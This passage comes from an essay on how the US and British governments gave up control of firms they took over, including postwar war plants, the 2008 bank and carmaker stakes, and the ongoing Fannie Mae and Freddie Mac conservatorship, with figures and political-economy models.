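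Higgs has some evidence for his view. In a *Fortune* poll of executives in May 1944, 51% expected their company's prospects to be better after the war than before it, and fewer than 9% expected them to be worse. Private investment rose from $10.6 billion in 1945 to $30.6 billion in 1946. But the executives also had many unfilled orders for peacetime goods, which would have made them optimistic anyway. Higgs is right that consumers did not pay for the boom by running down their bank balances, although textbooks used to claim they did. But consumers did cut their saving from 20% of income in 1945 to 4% in 1947, which suggests they were buying what they had gone without.

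Higgs mainly explains why the economy did well after control ended, rather than why control ended. The timing also limits how much investor confidence can explain, because Krug began lifting his orders within days of Japan's surrender, before anyone could know how investors would respond.

Confidence may still have kept the controls from coming back. In 1943 the economist Paul Samuelson warned that a hasty end to war production and price control would bring the worst unemployment any economy had ever faced. Mass unemployment would have been a strong argument for restoring control. But Henderson reports that unemployment averaged 3.5% from September 1945 to the end of 1948, even though military-related employment had fallen by more than 22 million.

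Japan kept its controls until April 1949, and Okazaki's study of its coal mines helps to explain why. Imports in 1946 were 13% of their prewar level, so nearly everything was scarce. A public corporation bought each mine's coal at a price that covered that mine's costs and sold it for less, and the government paid the difference. A state bank lent firms money to cover losses. Managers conceded higher wages because they expected the state to pay for them. Economists call this expectation that the state will cover a firm's losses a soft budget constraint, and it weakens the pressure to be efficient. The American occupiers ended the system by imposing a balanced budget and banning new loans from the bank. Productivity then rose at the mines that had already been more efficient.

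A defeated country under occupation is only a rough comparison for the United States. But its mines and their workers had come to depend on the controls for income, while the largest American manufacturers expected to earn more without controls.

### What the government kept

Rent control outlasted the other price controls. The federal government kept it into the 1950s, and New York continued its own version, which still covers some apartments. Meat returned to shops within weeks of a price rise, but new housing takes years to build, so the original shortage persisted. Rent control had also created a new constituency of tenants, who had good reason to vote against decontrol because it would raise their monthly rent.

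The armed forces kept many arms plants, largely because nobody else had a use for them. *Forging the Sword* (Shiman and Webster, 1997) explains that aircraft-engine factories sold easily because they stood in industrial districts and could make other things. Aircraft assembly sheds were too large for most peacetime work. Ammunition plants were even harder to reuse, with buildings scattered across huge rural tracts and chemicals in the ground, and the Army wanted to keep most of them anyway. In 1948 the armed services held 158 plants on standby.

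Public and private property in the same plant could be almost impossible to separate. On Long Island, the aircraft maker Grumman might press the hull of an aluminium canoe on its own machine, in a factory owned by the Navy, on land owned by Grumman. Some arrangements like this survived to the end of the Cold War.

The government sold other plants to private owners with conditions attached. Under a "National Security Clause", the buyer could not alter the layout and had to be ready to return the plant to war production within 120 days. By 1948 the clause covered 234 plants, including some that the government had failed to sell. The clause left the government with some control over the plants, but it also made them harder to sell.

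How much the government recovered when it sold wartime assets depended on the terms of sale. When it offered its two wartime oil pipelines from Texas to the east coast on condition that they carry only petroleum, the best serious bid was $66 million. In 1947 it offered them again, but allowed natural gas and kept only the right to take the lines back in an emergency. This time it got $143 million, almost exactly what they had cost to build. The limit on everyday use seems to have put buyers off far more than an emergency right the government might never use.

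The Cold War made the government more reluctant to give up control. In March 1948 Lyndon Johnson, then a Texas congressman, asked Truman to hold up the sale of war plants until the world situation was clearer. Truman replied sharply that existing law already dealt with the matter, but in April he froze most sales for thirty days. Soon afterwards military planners put another 114 plants under the security clause. Even then, Congress required in a 1948 law that the reserve be no larger than an emergency would demand and that officials sell the rest as quickly as possible. Control lasted longer where it mattered to the Cold War, which partly explains why the state also kept atomic energy.

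The synthetic rubber plants are the clearest case of state control that outlasted the war because Congress would not approve a sale. The rubber companies were keen to buy them, but Japan's conquests in Asia had cut off most of America's natural rubber in 1942, and Congress had reserved the right to review any sale. It halted sales in March 1947, rejected the industry's plan for private ownership early the next year, and returned the plants to the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, with private companies operating them under contract. Congress did not pass a law to sell them until 1953. Even then, under the U.S. Code, either house had thirty days to veto the contract for at least one of the plants.

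## How did governments sell the stakes they took in 2008?

In the financial crisis of 2008, governments took control of firms mainly by buying shares, which they could later sell to almost any investor. By contrast, few firms could use the large, specialised factories that the American government had to sell in 1945. Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) in October 2008, and the US Treasury used it to put money into hundreds of banks, the insurer AIG and two carmakers. Britain bought large stakes in two banks, Lloyds and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS, later renamed NatWest).

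Both governments have now sold all their shares in the firms below, though the sales took anything from about two years to nearly seventeen. (Washington still controls the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which it took over in the same month that it rescued AIG.)

| Firm | Sum put in | Peak stake | Method of sale | Exit | Sum recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | $45bn | About 34% | Gradual sales, then one large offering | December 2010 | $57bn |
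| AIG | $182.3bn (maximum commitment) | 92% | Six public offerings | December 2012 | $205.0bn |
| General Motors | $49.5bn | 60.8% | Stock-market flotation, then gradual sales | December 2013 | $39bn |
| Chrysler | $10.7bn | 9.85% | Loan repayments, then sale of shares to Fiat | 2011 | $9.5bn |
| Lloyds | £20.3bn | 43% | Two block sales, then gradual sales | May 2017 | £21.2bn |
| RBS | £45.5bn | 84.4% | Block sales, sales back to the bank, gradual sales | May 2025 | £35bn |

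### The American sales

The Treasury first paid Citigroup $45 billion for preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and normally carries no vote. In July 2009 it swapped $25 billion of this stock for 7.7 billion ordinary shares at $3.25 each. Citigroup repaid the other $20 billion that December. The Treasury sold its shares during 2010 at an average of $4.14, and the Treasury's *Taxpayers Receive $10.5 Billion in Proceeds Today from Final Sale* put the total profit at $12 billion or more. A little under $7 billion of that came from the rise in the share price, and most of the rest came from dividends and interest.

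AIG's rescue was four times as large, and most of the money came from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. AIG sold several foreign life-insurance businesses to pay its debts and shrank by nearly half. A restructuring in January 2011 left the Treasury with 92% of the ordinary shares, all of which the Treasury sold in six offerings within two years. The Treasury said the September 2012 offering, for $20.7 billion, was the largest sale of ordinary shares in American history at the time.

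General Motors (GM) went through bankruptcy in 2009, so the new company had no listed shares until its flotation in November 2010. The Treasury sold 45% of its holding in the flotation, at $33 a share. It sold its last shares through what the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Updated Timing on Exit of GM Investment* calls pre-defined written trading plans. The sales ended on 9 December 2013 with a loss of $10.5 billion, according to The Columbian's *Government sells remaining stake in GM, loses $10.5B on bailout* (2013). The Treasury was mainly a lender to Chrysler, which refinanced its government loans in 2011. Chrysler's Italian partner, Fiat, bought the Treasury's shares. ProPublica's *Chrysler* puts the loss at $1.2 billion.

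### The British sales

Britain sold its stakes mainly through accelerated book-builds and trading plans. In an accelerated book-build, investment banks collect orders from large investors over a few hours and sell them a block of shares at a small discount. In a trading plan, a broker sells a few shares every day at the market price, as long as the price stays above a set minimum.

The British government sold about 14% of Lloyds in two book-builds, in September 2013 and March 2014, and the rest through two trading plans. Retail Banker International reports that the government got back £894 million more than it paid, not counting the cost of borrowing the money. *The return of Lloyds Banking Group to private ownership* (2018), a review by the National Audit Office, Britain's public-spending auditor, simulated more than 680 million ways of selling the trading-plan shares in four book-builds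 instead. Hardly any would have raised more.

The government held three book-builds for RBS (now NatWest) shares between 2015 and 2021, and sold shares back to the bank five times. A trading plan that ran from August 2021 to May 2025 raised £13.2 billion, more than all of those sales combined, according to HM Treasury's *NatWest Group* (2025). Ministers also considered selling Lloyds and NatWest shares to the general public but dropped both ideas because small investors would have wanted a larger discount.

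### What pushed governments to leave

The American and British governments both said early that they did not want to keep their stakes. The Obama administration called the government a "reluctant shareholder" in the carmakers, and in July 2009 the US Treasury made selling as soon as practicable one of its guiding principles. The British Treasury said it should not be a permanent investor in banks. Neither policy included a deadline. The same British policy covered Lloyds and RBS, yet the government sold its last shares in them eight years apart. A declared policy therefore does little to determine when a government sells, but anyone who wants to keep a stake then has to explain why. If Klaassen is right that Washington has no exit strategy for the stakes it has bought since 2025, officials who want to keep those stakes don't face even that pressure.

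Britain also gave the job of selling to a separate company, UK Financial Investments (UKFI), which the Treasury owned but kept at arm's length. UKFI was to manage the bank shares commercially, protect their value and find a way to sell them. Because it had no other purpose, its staff were unlikely to lobby for keeping the banks in state ownership. It stopped trading in March 2018, when its parent company took over its remaining work. UKFI was not fully independent, because although it devised the first Lloyds sale, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, decided the form and timing (National Audit Office, 2013). The United States had no such company, yet a team inside the US Treasury handled the carmakers and finished years earlier, so an arm's-length body is probably helpful but not essential.

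A seller with a mandate to sell may also accept a lower price as fair. When UKFI valued Lloyds, it assumed that the bank would pay £908 million a year in compliance and similar charges forever. This reduced its estimate of the bank's value, which made lower market prices look acceptable. The National Audit Office found that without this assumption, most of the Lloyds sales would have fallen outside UKFI's core range of fair value, though it still viewed the sales favourably overall.

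Stock-market listings helped governments a great deal in selling their stakes. British officials designed the RBS rescue to keep the bank's listing so that they could sell quickly. They kept the government's holding below 75% of the ordinary shares and put the rest of its investment into non-voting shares. A government can sell listed shares to many buyers in small amounts, so Britain did not need a large investor to buy a big stake in RBS, and none ever offered. Selling at the market price also protects officials from the charge that they gave a public asset to a friend.

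TARP's terms gave banks their own reasons to repay the government. The Congressional Budget Office's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2020) explains that a bank in the main programme faced limits on executive pay, dividends and share buybacks while it kept the money. The dividend it owed the Treasury rose from 5% to 9% after five years. By January 2020 only about $20 million of the original $205 billion remained outstanding. It is hard to say how much of this decline the pay limits caused, because most banks would have wanted to stop paying 9% anyway.

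Incentives of this kind work best when the firm can end the arrangement itself. A bank that had issued preferred stock to the Treasury could raise money from investors and repay the government. GM's managers had similar reasons to want the government gone. Lange (2013) reported for Reuters that its exit allowed the company to pay dividends and perhaps offer better salaries to outside candidates for chief executive. But the Treasury held ordinary shares in GM, so the managers mostly had to wait for it to sell.

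State ownership was also embarrassing. Critics nicknamed GM "Government Motors", and its executives and dealers told reporters that the stigma hurt car sales, according to MotorwayAmerica's *U.S. sells last shares of GM; no more 'Government Motors'* (2013). But embarrassment can delay the sale of a stake, because a minister who sells below the purchase price has to announce a loss.

All these pressures applied to RBS at least as strongly as to Lloyds. The two banks differed mainly in their condition. RBS lost money for nine years in a row, more than £50 billion in total, and investors could not tell how much it would have to pay in fines and lawsuits. The exit policies and incentives help explain why neither government tried to keep its shares, but each firm's recovery better explains when the governments sold them.

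### Selling RBS at a loss, or waiting

In August 2015, the British government had to decide whether to sell some of its RBS shares at a loss or wait. It had paid the equivalent of 502p a share, and the price was now 338p.

The National Audit Office's *The first sale of shares in Royal Bank of Scotland* (2017) shows that, after some small receipts, the government needed 499p a share to recover its money. Including the cost of borrowing that money, at 3.7% a year, it needed 625p. At that rate, the break-even price rises by about 23p for every year the government waits to sell. In May 2015, UKFI officials valued the shares at between 210p and 499p and thought the government would probably never recover what it had paid.

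The British government sold 630 million shares in Royal Bank of Scotland, 5.4% of the bank, at 330p each. The sale raised £2.1 billion, £1.1 billion less than the shares had cost, or £1.9 billion less including interest. The Chancellor, George Osborne, said the purchase price was not relevant. He was right, because the government had already spent that money whether it sold or not. The useful comparison was between the price at the time and the price the government could expect later, less the cost of waiting.

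Osborne sold 630 million RBS shares at 330p each. IBTimes UK's *Loss on Government's RBS stake sale almost doubles to £1.9bn* reports that the sale drew severe criticism because the shares were at their lowest price for a year. The last column applies the auditor's 3.7% interest rate to the 330p, for comparison with the shares' value had he kept them.

| Date | Share price | Value of 630 million shares | Price needed to match the 2015 sale |
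|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | 330p | £2.08bn | 330p |
| Early 2017 | 234p | £1.47bn | About 349p |
| March 2021 | 190.5p | £1.20bn | About 405p |

Had the government kept the shares it sold in 2015, it would have been about £880 million worse off by March 2021, before interest. UKGI's *NatWest Group* records that the government sold other shares at 190.5p that month. Dividends, which restarted in 2018, would have offset only a small part of the loss. The shares rose strongly before the last sales in 2025, so an owner who waited the full decade may have come out ahead. But nobody could have known that in 2015, and waiting would have meant ten more years of state ownership.

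The government kept most of its RBS stake for longer than planned. In 2015 it planned to sell three quarters of the stake by 2020. In November 2016 a new Chancellor put further sales on hold until RBS had dealt with its legal and regulatory problems, and the pandemic ruled out sales in 2020. After the March 2021 sale the government still owned 59.8% of the bank.

When the government sold its last RBS shares in 2025, ministers told Parliament that the aim of the rescue, financial stability, "has long been achieved" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). State control of RBS therefore outlasted its purpose by years, but this looks more like delay than lock-in. The growing loss did not trap the government, which sold shares at 190.5p even though it could have objected that the loss was now far larger than in 2015.

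The final loss of £10.5 billion leaves out the cost of borrowing £45.5 billion for many years, so in that respect it is too low. The UK government's *Government completes exit from NatWest* also counts as receipts £3.8 billion in fees that RBS paid for insurance against losses on its loans and for a promise of emergency capital. This is generous, because the state carried real risks in return for those fees. Without the fees, the shortfall would be about £14.3 billion.

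However, the figure leaves out the benefit of preventing the collapse of one of the world's largest banks. The government argues that doing nothing would almost certainly have cost far more, and cites Britain's independent fiscal forecaster in support. That is very likely true, although the government is not a neutral judge of its own rescue. The government paid more for the shares than they later proved to be worth, but the loss does not by itself mean that officials sold them badly. The auditor concluded that they sold the first batch about as skilfully as anyone could expect.

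### How far the owners used their power

The US Treasury named 10 of GM's 13 directors, 3 of Chrysler's 9, 2 of AIG's 13 and none of Citigroup's 15, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The Treasury could have made business decisions at GM, but it promised to vote only on core matters such as electing directors and approving major transactions.

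GAO's *Treasury's Exit from GM and Chrysler Highlights Competing Goals* (2011) found that the Treasury stayed out of GM's management during the company's flotation. Treasury officials made no comment on the operating risks that came up in the preparations, because they did not want to tell GM how to handle them. GM's officials said that the Treasury behaved like any large shareholder and did not interfere. They had some reason to speak well of their biggest owner, but the Treasury also had a financial reason to hold back, because potential investors kept asking about government involvement and any sign of meddling would have lowered the share price.

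Congress was less restrained than the Treasury. GM's rescue plan required it to cut its network of dealers, and it missed the target. GM officials said the company had reinstated some dealers by choice and others because of arbitration required by federal law. Car dealers operate in almost every congressional district, so their support in Congress is not surprising. The Treasury's hands-off policy could not prevent this intervention, because Congress acted through legislation and did not need to vote the government's shares.

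The British government got more involved in strategy. In 2013 the Treasury reviewed whether to split RBS into a good bank and a bad one, and published its conclusions on the same day that RBS announced an internal "bad bank" for its worst assets. UKFI helped form the new strategy, which gave it inside information, so it could not legally sell shares until that information was public or out of date. Because this involvement delayed the sale, a government that wants to sell quickly has a practical reason to stay out of a firm's strategic decisions. The intervention may still have been worthwhile, since investors became more interested in RBS once its strategy was clear.

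### Why profit is a poor test

Politicians and newspapers usually judge these exits by whether taxpayers made money, but the answer depends on what they count. The US Treasury reports a gain of $22.7 billion on AIG, while the Congressional Budget Office (2024) reports a loss of $15 billion.

Both figures are correct. The Treasury counts everything that it and the Federal Reserve put in and got back. The Budget Office counts only TARP, which paid out $68 billion and recovered $54 billion, and it adjusts for the time the money was tied up. About a third of the AIG shares the Treasury sold had come through the Federal Reserve's part of the rescue, at no cost to TARP. At the average sale price, those shares brought in roughly $17.5 billion. Without that money, the Treasury's own $5 billion gain becomes a loss of about $12.5 billion.

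Official figures for TARP as a whole also conflict. In December 2013 Treasury officials said taxpayers had recovered more than the bailouts cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sells rest of GM stock* (2013). The Congressional Budget Office's final estimate is a cost of $31 billion. Nearly all of that corresponds to grants to help homeowners avoid foreclosure, which did not have to be repaid.

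A government that sells quickly may also have to accept a loss. Before GM's flotation, the Treasury held roughly 912 million shares and needed an average of about $45 for each, or about $41 billion in total, to recover its whole investment. It sold 412 million of them at $33 and received $13.5 billion. The remaining 500 million then had to bring in more than $27 billion, which raised the break-even price to over $54 a share. The Treasury could have waited to sell, and GM's shares did rise by nearly 42% in 2013, but waiting would have kept GM under state ownership for longer.

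The Congressional Oversight Panel (2011), which Congress set up to oversee TARP, complained that the Treasury had at various times said it wanted to save jobs, earn the best return and leave as fast as possible. Since these aims conflict, almost any result would satisfy one of them. A high sale price also doesn't show whether the government kept a veto.

To judge how well a government gave up control of a firm, it is more useful to ask when private owners regained control of the firm's decisions, how long after the emergency ended that happened, and whether the government kept any special rights. The US government's exit from AIG does well on all three. The government sold its last AIG shares in December 2012, and in March 2013 AIG paid about $25 million for the Treasury's remaining options to buy its stock, which left the Treasury with no stake in the company.

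## Why are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still under government control?

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from the banks and other companies that make them, so lenders get their money back quickly and can lend it again. They put the loans into trusts and issue bonds that pass the borrowers' payments on to investors. For a fee, they guarantee those payments, so if a borrower stops paying, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac pays the bondholders instead. Congress set up Fannie Mae in 1938 and Freddie Mac in 1970. By the end of 2024 they guaranteed about half of all outstanding American mortgage debt, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and the Future of Housing Finance*.

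Before the 2008 crisis, private shareholders owned both firms. Investors assumed the government would never let the firms fail, although no law guaranteed this, so the firms could borrow cheaply. They held little capital of their own to absorb losses. When house prices fell, they had more than $5 trillion of bonds and guarantees outstanding. In September 2008 the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), a regulator that Congress had created only that July, put both into conservatorship. The US Treasury had sold its shares in AIG and the carmakers by the end of 2013, but the FHFA still runs the two mortgage firms more than 18 years after taking them over.

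### Who decides and who profits

The U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities* lists twelve grounds for a takeover, from insolvency to money laundering, including the consent of the firm's board. Once in charge as conservator, the FHFA has all the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers. A firm has 30 days to challenge the takeover in court. After that, the law forbids judges to "restrain or affect" the conservator's use of its powers, a rule that a federal appeals court cited in *Christopher Roberts, et al v. FHFA, et al* (2018). The conservator's legal purpose is to put the firm in a "sound and solvent condition", but the law sets no deadline for doing so.

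Both firms still have boards, and investors trade their shares, but the directors owe their duties only to the FHFA, according to Fannie Mae's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors. Bill Pulte, whom Trump appointed to lead the FHFA in March 2025, made himself chairman of both boards. The economist Simon Johnson, a director Pulte dismissed, told NPR that this was legally dubious because federal law bars the head of the FHFA from holding any position at either firm. The agency maintains that Pulte has the authority, according to GBH's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026).

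The FHFA has the control rights, and the Treasury has most of the cash-flow rights. The day after the takeover, the Treasury promised each firm up to $100 billion to keep its net worth (assets minus debts) above zero, and it later raised that limit. In return, it received senior preferred shares, which carry no vote but rank ahead of all other shares, and warrants (options) to buy 79.9% of each firm's ordinary shares at a nominal price.

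The senior shares give the Treasury a claim that must be paid before other shareholders get anything. The claim started at $1 billion for each firm and rose by a dollar for every dollar the firm drew from the Treasury. The firms also owed the Treasury a yearly dividend of 10% of the claim. By 2012 they had drawn a total of $187 billion, so the dividend came to about $19 billion a year. When they earned less than that, they drew more from the Treasury to pay the dividend, which increased the next one. *The Ghost of Nightmare Past, Present, and Future*, from Georgetown's Steers Center, attributes much of the money drawn to non-cash write-downs, since the firms' underlying cash flows had begun to stabilise.

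In August 2012 the Treasury and the FHFA replaced the 10% dividend with the net worth sweep, which required each firm to hand over nearly all its net worth every quarter. FHFA's *Senior Preferred Stock Purchase Agreements* defends the change as a way to secure the profits for taxpayers and stop the firms from borrowing from the Treasury to pay the Treasury's dividends. The sweep did both, but it also kept the firms from building up capital. In 2013 the firms reversed many of their earlier write-downs and earned more than $132 billion, which went to the Treasury.

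These payments counted as dividends, not repayments, so they did not reduce the Treasury's claim. Freddie Mac has drawn $71.6 billion from the Treasury and paid it $119.7 billion, yet the Treasury's claim on the firm was $146.6 billion in June 2026 (Freddie Mac, 2026).

Shareholders brought more than a dozen lawsuits against the sweep, seeking to loosen the government's hold on the firms. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court let the sweep stand but ruled that the president must be able to dismiss the FHFA's director at will. The ruling made the firms' conservator more dependent on the president.

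### Why profits have not freed the firms

The Treasury ended the sweep in stages. It let each firm keep $3 billion from late 2017, raised the limits to $25 billion for Fannie Mae and $20 billion for Freddie Mac in September 2019, and in January 2021 let them keep their profits until they met the FHFA's capital rules. But under the current terms, any rise in a firm's net worth adds the same amount to the Treasury's claim one quarter later. The firms' filings give these combined figures:

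| Date | Net worth | Treasury's claim one quarter later | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | $179.4bn | $373.5bn | $194.1bn |
| End of June 2026 | $194.3bn | $388.4bn | $194.1bn |

The two firms added almost $15 billion to their net worth in six months, but the gap between their net worth and the Treasury's claim did not shrink. The Real Estate Roundtable rounds the claim up to $400 billion for early 2026 and puts required capital at $328 billion.

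The Treasury's senior shares do not count as capital, which makes the capital rules even harder to meet. In June 2026 Fannie Mae needed $194 billion of capital, including safety buffers. Its net worth was $116.5 billion, but after subtracting the senior shares and some tax assets, its capital under the rules was about minus $14 billion, leaving it $208 billion short. Fannie Mae earned $4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it would need more than twelve years to fill the gap, and the Treasury's claim on it would grow by another $208 billion over that time.

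The Treasury could shorten the wait by swapping its senior shares for ordinary ones, which count toward the required capital, much as it did at AIG in 2011. Fannie Mae's capital would rise at once to at least $107 billion. But a swap on that scale could leave the old shareholders with almost nothing. If the Treasury instead cancelled its claim, many of those shareholders would make huge profits at public expense. Any middle course requires an official to decide how much to give them and defend the figure.

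The Treasury and the FHFA can easily change the contracts they signed, and have rewritten them at least eight times since 2008. But ending government control has become politically harder. In 2012, before the sweep, a Treasury secretary who wanted to cancel the claim would have had to write off about $189 billion. By September 2026 the figure was $388 billion. 2012 is a fairer starting point than September 2008, when the firms could not have survived on their own, and control appears to have become more entrenched since then.

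### Who gains from control?

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones in politics. A rule with concentrated benefits and thinly spread costs attracts organised defenders but few opponents. For example, if a rule gives ten companies $100 million a year each and costs 100 million households $12 each, the households lose $1.2 billion while the companies gain only $1 billion. But each company would gladly hire lobbyists to protect its $100 million, while hardly any household would campaign to save $12, especially as it would get the saving anyway if others did the work.

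At Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, though, one of the groups with the most concentrated interest in the outcome wants government control to end. After the 2008 collapse, hedge funds bought the old shares very cheaply, hoping the government would one day release the firms. GBH reports that Bill Ackman's fund held a stake worth about $1 billion in early 2025, and that Ackman is a major Trump donor. If concentrated benefits decided the matter, these investors would probably have won the firms' release by now.

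Many groups also benefit from control. Home buyers get cheaper loans. If the firms left conservatorship without a legal guarantee, the Real Estate Roundtable warns, mortgage rates could rise by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, which would cost a typical buyer $500 to $2,000 a year. That is much more than $12, and people notice it when they apply for a mortgage. Owners who already have fixed-rate loans would not pay more unless they moved or refinanced. Lenders can pass default risk to state-backed firms, and bond investors know that the Treasury still has about $254 billion of its original commitment available. Borrowers are not organised, but lenders, builders and estate agents have trade associations that can argue for them.

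The FHFA would still regulate the firms after release, so most of its staff could keep their jobs. Its director would lose much more, including the power to hire and fire executives at two companies with nearly $8 trillion of assets.

The president is probably the most important beneficiary of government control. In January 2026 Trump ordered the firms to buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds. Heavy buying raises the bonds' price and so lowers their yield, which lets lenders offer cheaper mortgages. Trump did not need Congress to approve the money. *From $40 billion to $225 billion* (Slodysko, 2026) reported that on 12 January the FHFA emailed the firms to raise the limit on each one's bond holdings from $40 billion to $225 billion. Pulte said the purchases would still not exceed $200 billion.

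An analyst at the credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS thought the purchases could cut mortgage rates by 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points. Edward Pinto, a former Fannie Mae executive now at the American Enterprise Institute, called the plan a "sugar high". The average 30-year rate was 6.49% at the end of June 2026, slightly higher than in March, but this is weak evidence of the purchases' effect because many other things affect mortgage rates.

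Even if the purchases achieved little, they gave officials a reason to keep the firms. Pulte recalled that people had wanted Trump to sell in his first term, and added, "Thank God we didn't do that", because the firms could now spend $200 billion on bonds. National Mortgage News' *GSE 'IPO' ready for 2.5-5% initial sale if Trump OKs* reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent put lower mortgage payments ahead of an exit. Unlike borrowers or lenders, these officials can end government control themselves, but now that they use the firms for housing policy, they would lose that tool by doing so.

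### How uncertainty protects the status quo

Voters may also resist a release that would benefit most of them. The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 how this can happen even when everyone is rational and nobody lobbies. Suppose 100 people vote on whether to release the firms. The sums here are invented:

| Number of people | What release would bring each one | What each one expects when voting |
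|---|---|---|
| 40 | A gain of $300 | A gain of $300 |
| 20 | A gain of $300 | A loss of $100 |
| 40 | A loss of $300 | A loss of $100 |

The first 40 people know that they will gain. The other 60 know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, so each one expects

(20 × $300 − 40 × $300) / 60 = −$100.

All 60 vote no, so release fails 60 to 40. Yet 60 of the 100 people would have gained from it, and the group as a whole would have been $6,000 better off.

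Now suppose the government releases the firms without a vote. Everyone soon learns whether they have gained or lost, and a proposal to bring back control fails 60 to 40. The same people would keep whichever arrangement they already had, which Fernandez and Rodrik call status quo bias. The winners could offer to compensate the losers, but the uncertain voters might reasonably doubt that a majority would still pay after the vote.

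Much about a release is uncertain. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, told NPR that nobody could say what capital the firms would have to hold, how the government would regulate them, or whether they would be truly private. Borrowers with modest incomes cannot tell whether lenders would charge them more or stop offering the loans they need. The Steers Center cites research by Francesco D'Acunto which found that even small increases in guarantee fees lead lenders to turn away from the mortgages the two firms buy, which makes it harder for middle-class families to buy homes.

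But the model explains the deadlock only if a majority would gain from release, and nobody has shown that. If most borrowers would pay more and get nothing in return, they are right to oppose it and there is no bias to explain. The public has not voted on the matter either. Uncertainty may mainly affect officials, who would take the blame if rates rose and get little credit if they didn't.

### Two attempts to leave

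The first Trump administration made a serious attempt to end government control in September 2019, when the Treasury published a housing reform plan and let the firms keep up to $45 billion of capital between them. On 14 January 2021, six days before Trump left office, the Treasury and the FHFA agreed that the firms could keep further profits. The *Treasury Department Blueprint on Next Steps for GSE Reform* (2021) states that the conservatorships "were not meant to be indefinite". The deal allowed the firms to raise private money and leave conservatorship once they met certain conditions, and the Treasury promised to work on restructuring its stake.

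The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Treasury, FHFA Reverse ‘Net Worth Sweep’ at Fannie and Freddie* predicted that the Biden administration would struggle to undo the deal. Biden's officials suspended parts of it within eight months but still let the firms keep their profits. On 2 January 2025, less than three weeks before Trump returned to office, they removed a clause that had let the FHFA end the conservatorship without the Treasury's consent under certain conditions (Fannie Mae, 2025). The new terms also call for public comment before any release. The Treasury's warrants were still due to expire in September 2028, but Bisnow reports that the Treasury expected an extension if one was needed to avoid a disorderly exit.

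The Treasury's veto is a small obstacle when one president can replace both the Treasury secretary and the head of the FHFA. Investors evidently agreed, since the firms' ordinary shares rose by more than 700% after the 2024 election, and by late 2025 investors valued the two companies at over $20 billion.

In May 2025 Trump wrote that he was working on "TAKING THESE AMAZING COMPANIES PUBLIC", but that the government would keep its implicit guarantees and he would keep overseeing the companies. Pulte then said that the government could sell shares and keep the firms in conservatorship. Bessent thought a 3% to 6% stake might raise about $30 billion. Such a sale would have brought in private money without returning any decisions to private owners. The shares would also have been hard to price, because buyers would not have known how much would be left for them after the Treasury's claim.

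In early 2026 Pulte said that a sale of 2.5% to 5% was ready if Trump approved it. Investors were losing faith, and the share prices fell about 70% in the six months to mid-March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fannie and Freddie Shares Tank as Doubt Swirls About Trump Plans* (2026). In June Pulte took on a second job as spy chief, and analysts expected further delay, according to Martinez's *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions* (2026).

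On 20 October 2026, Bessent put off the question of releasing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, saying he expected to be "tackling the ownership structure" in the next year or the one after (Mueller 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). *How the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Privatization Fell Apart* (Pascus 2026) reports that the privatization had collapsed by November and links the failure to Trump and Pulte, among other causes.

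The second attempt is evidence against political change as a force that ends state control. The new administration included officials who favoured an exit, some of its wealthy supporters would have profited from one, and the firms were earning billions every quarter. But the administration had also promised cheaper housing, and it could use the firms to pursue that only while it controlled them.

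### The arguments for keeping control and for release

The case for keeping control begins with the firms' record under private ownership. Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, points out that they could not support the mortgage market in 2008, when it most needed them, and expects loans to become much harder to get in downturns if they go private again. The firms are also too large for any government to let them fail. James Lockhart, who ran the FHFA when it took them over, described the old arrangement as "heads, the shareholders win; tails, the taxpayers lose", and wants the government to fix it before releasing them. Zandi thinks a share sale would not make taxpayers richer, because they would be exchanging an asset for its price in cash. Mike Calhoun of the Center for Responsible Lending told NPR that taxpayers might even get a poor price if officials sold shares before settling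 how the firms would leave conservatorship. Fortune's *Privatizing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac the wrong way* (2025) warns that a hasty exit would weaken the safeguards that have kept the housing market stable and risk another deep recession.

Supporters of release argue that private investors should bear the losses in the next crisis. In 2021 Mark Calabria, then head of the FHFA, warned that the firms risked failing in the next housing crisis unless they could raise private capital. This argument is somewhat weaker now that the firms have built up a combined net worth of $194 billion while in conservatorship, but their capital remains far below what the FHFA requires.

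The argument about political power has become stronger. Conservatorship was supposed to make the firms safer, and for years officials made them shrink their bond holdings. Then the FHFA lifted the limits in a single email. Jim Parrott, who advised President Obama on housing, asked whether the government was "letting the genie back out of the bottle". Separately, Fannie Mae began taking more interest-rate risk in late 2025, partly by buying long-term government bonds. A one-point rise in interest rates would have cost it about $0.4 billion at the end of 2025 and $3.1 billion six months later. The firm can afford that, and it says the change makes its earnings steadier. But its board answers only to the FHFA for the decision, not to shareholders as a private board would.

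Ackman also expects future presidents to use the firms for their own ends. In October 2026, he warned that Democrats could "weaponize" them and urged the administration to end the conservatorship by the end of 2027 (McAlinden, 2026, *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*). He would profit if the firms were released on good terms, but his concern is reasonable whichever party is in power.

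Congress could address much of the case on both sides by adopting a proposal to guarantee the firms' mortgage bonds by law and charge for the guarantee. The Real Estate Roundtable expects the guarantee would keep 30-year mortgage rates stable after the firms leave conservatorship. Borrowers and bond investors would keep most of what they now get from conservatorship, and taxpayers would be paid for the risk. A president could no longer use the conservatorship to order bond purchases. The House Financial Services Committee has explored an overhaul of housing finance, but nobody has introduced a bill.

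## How do specialised capabilities and secrecy keep control in place?

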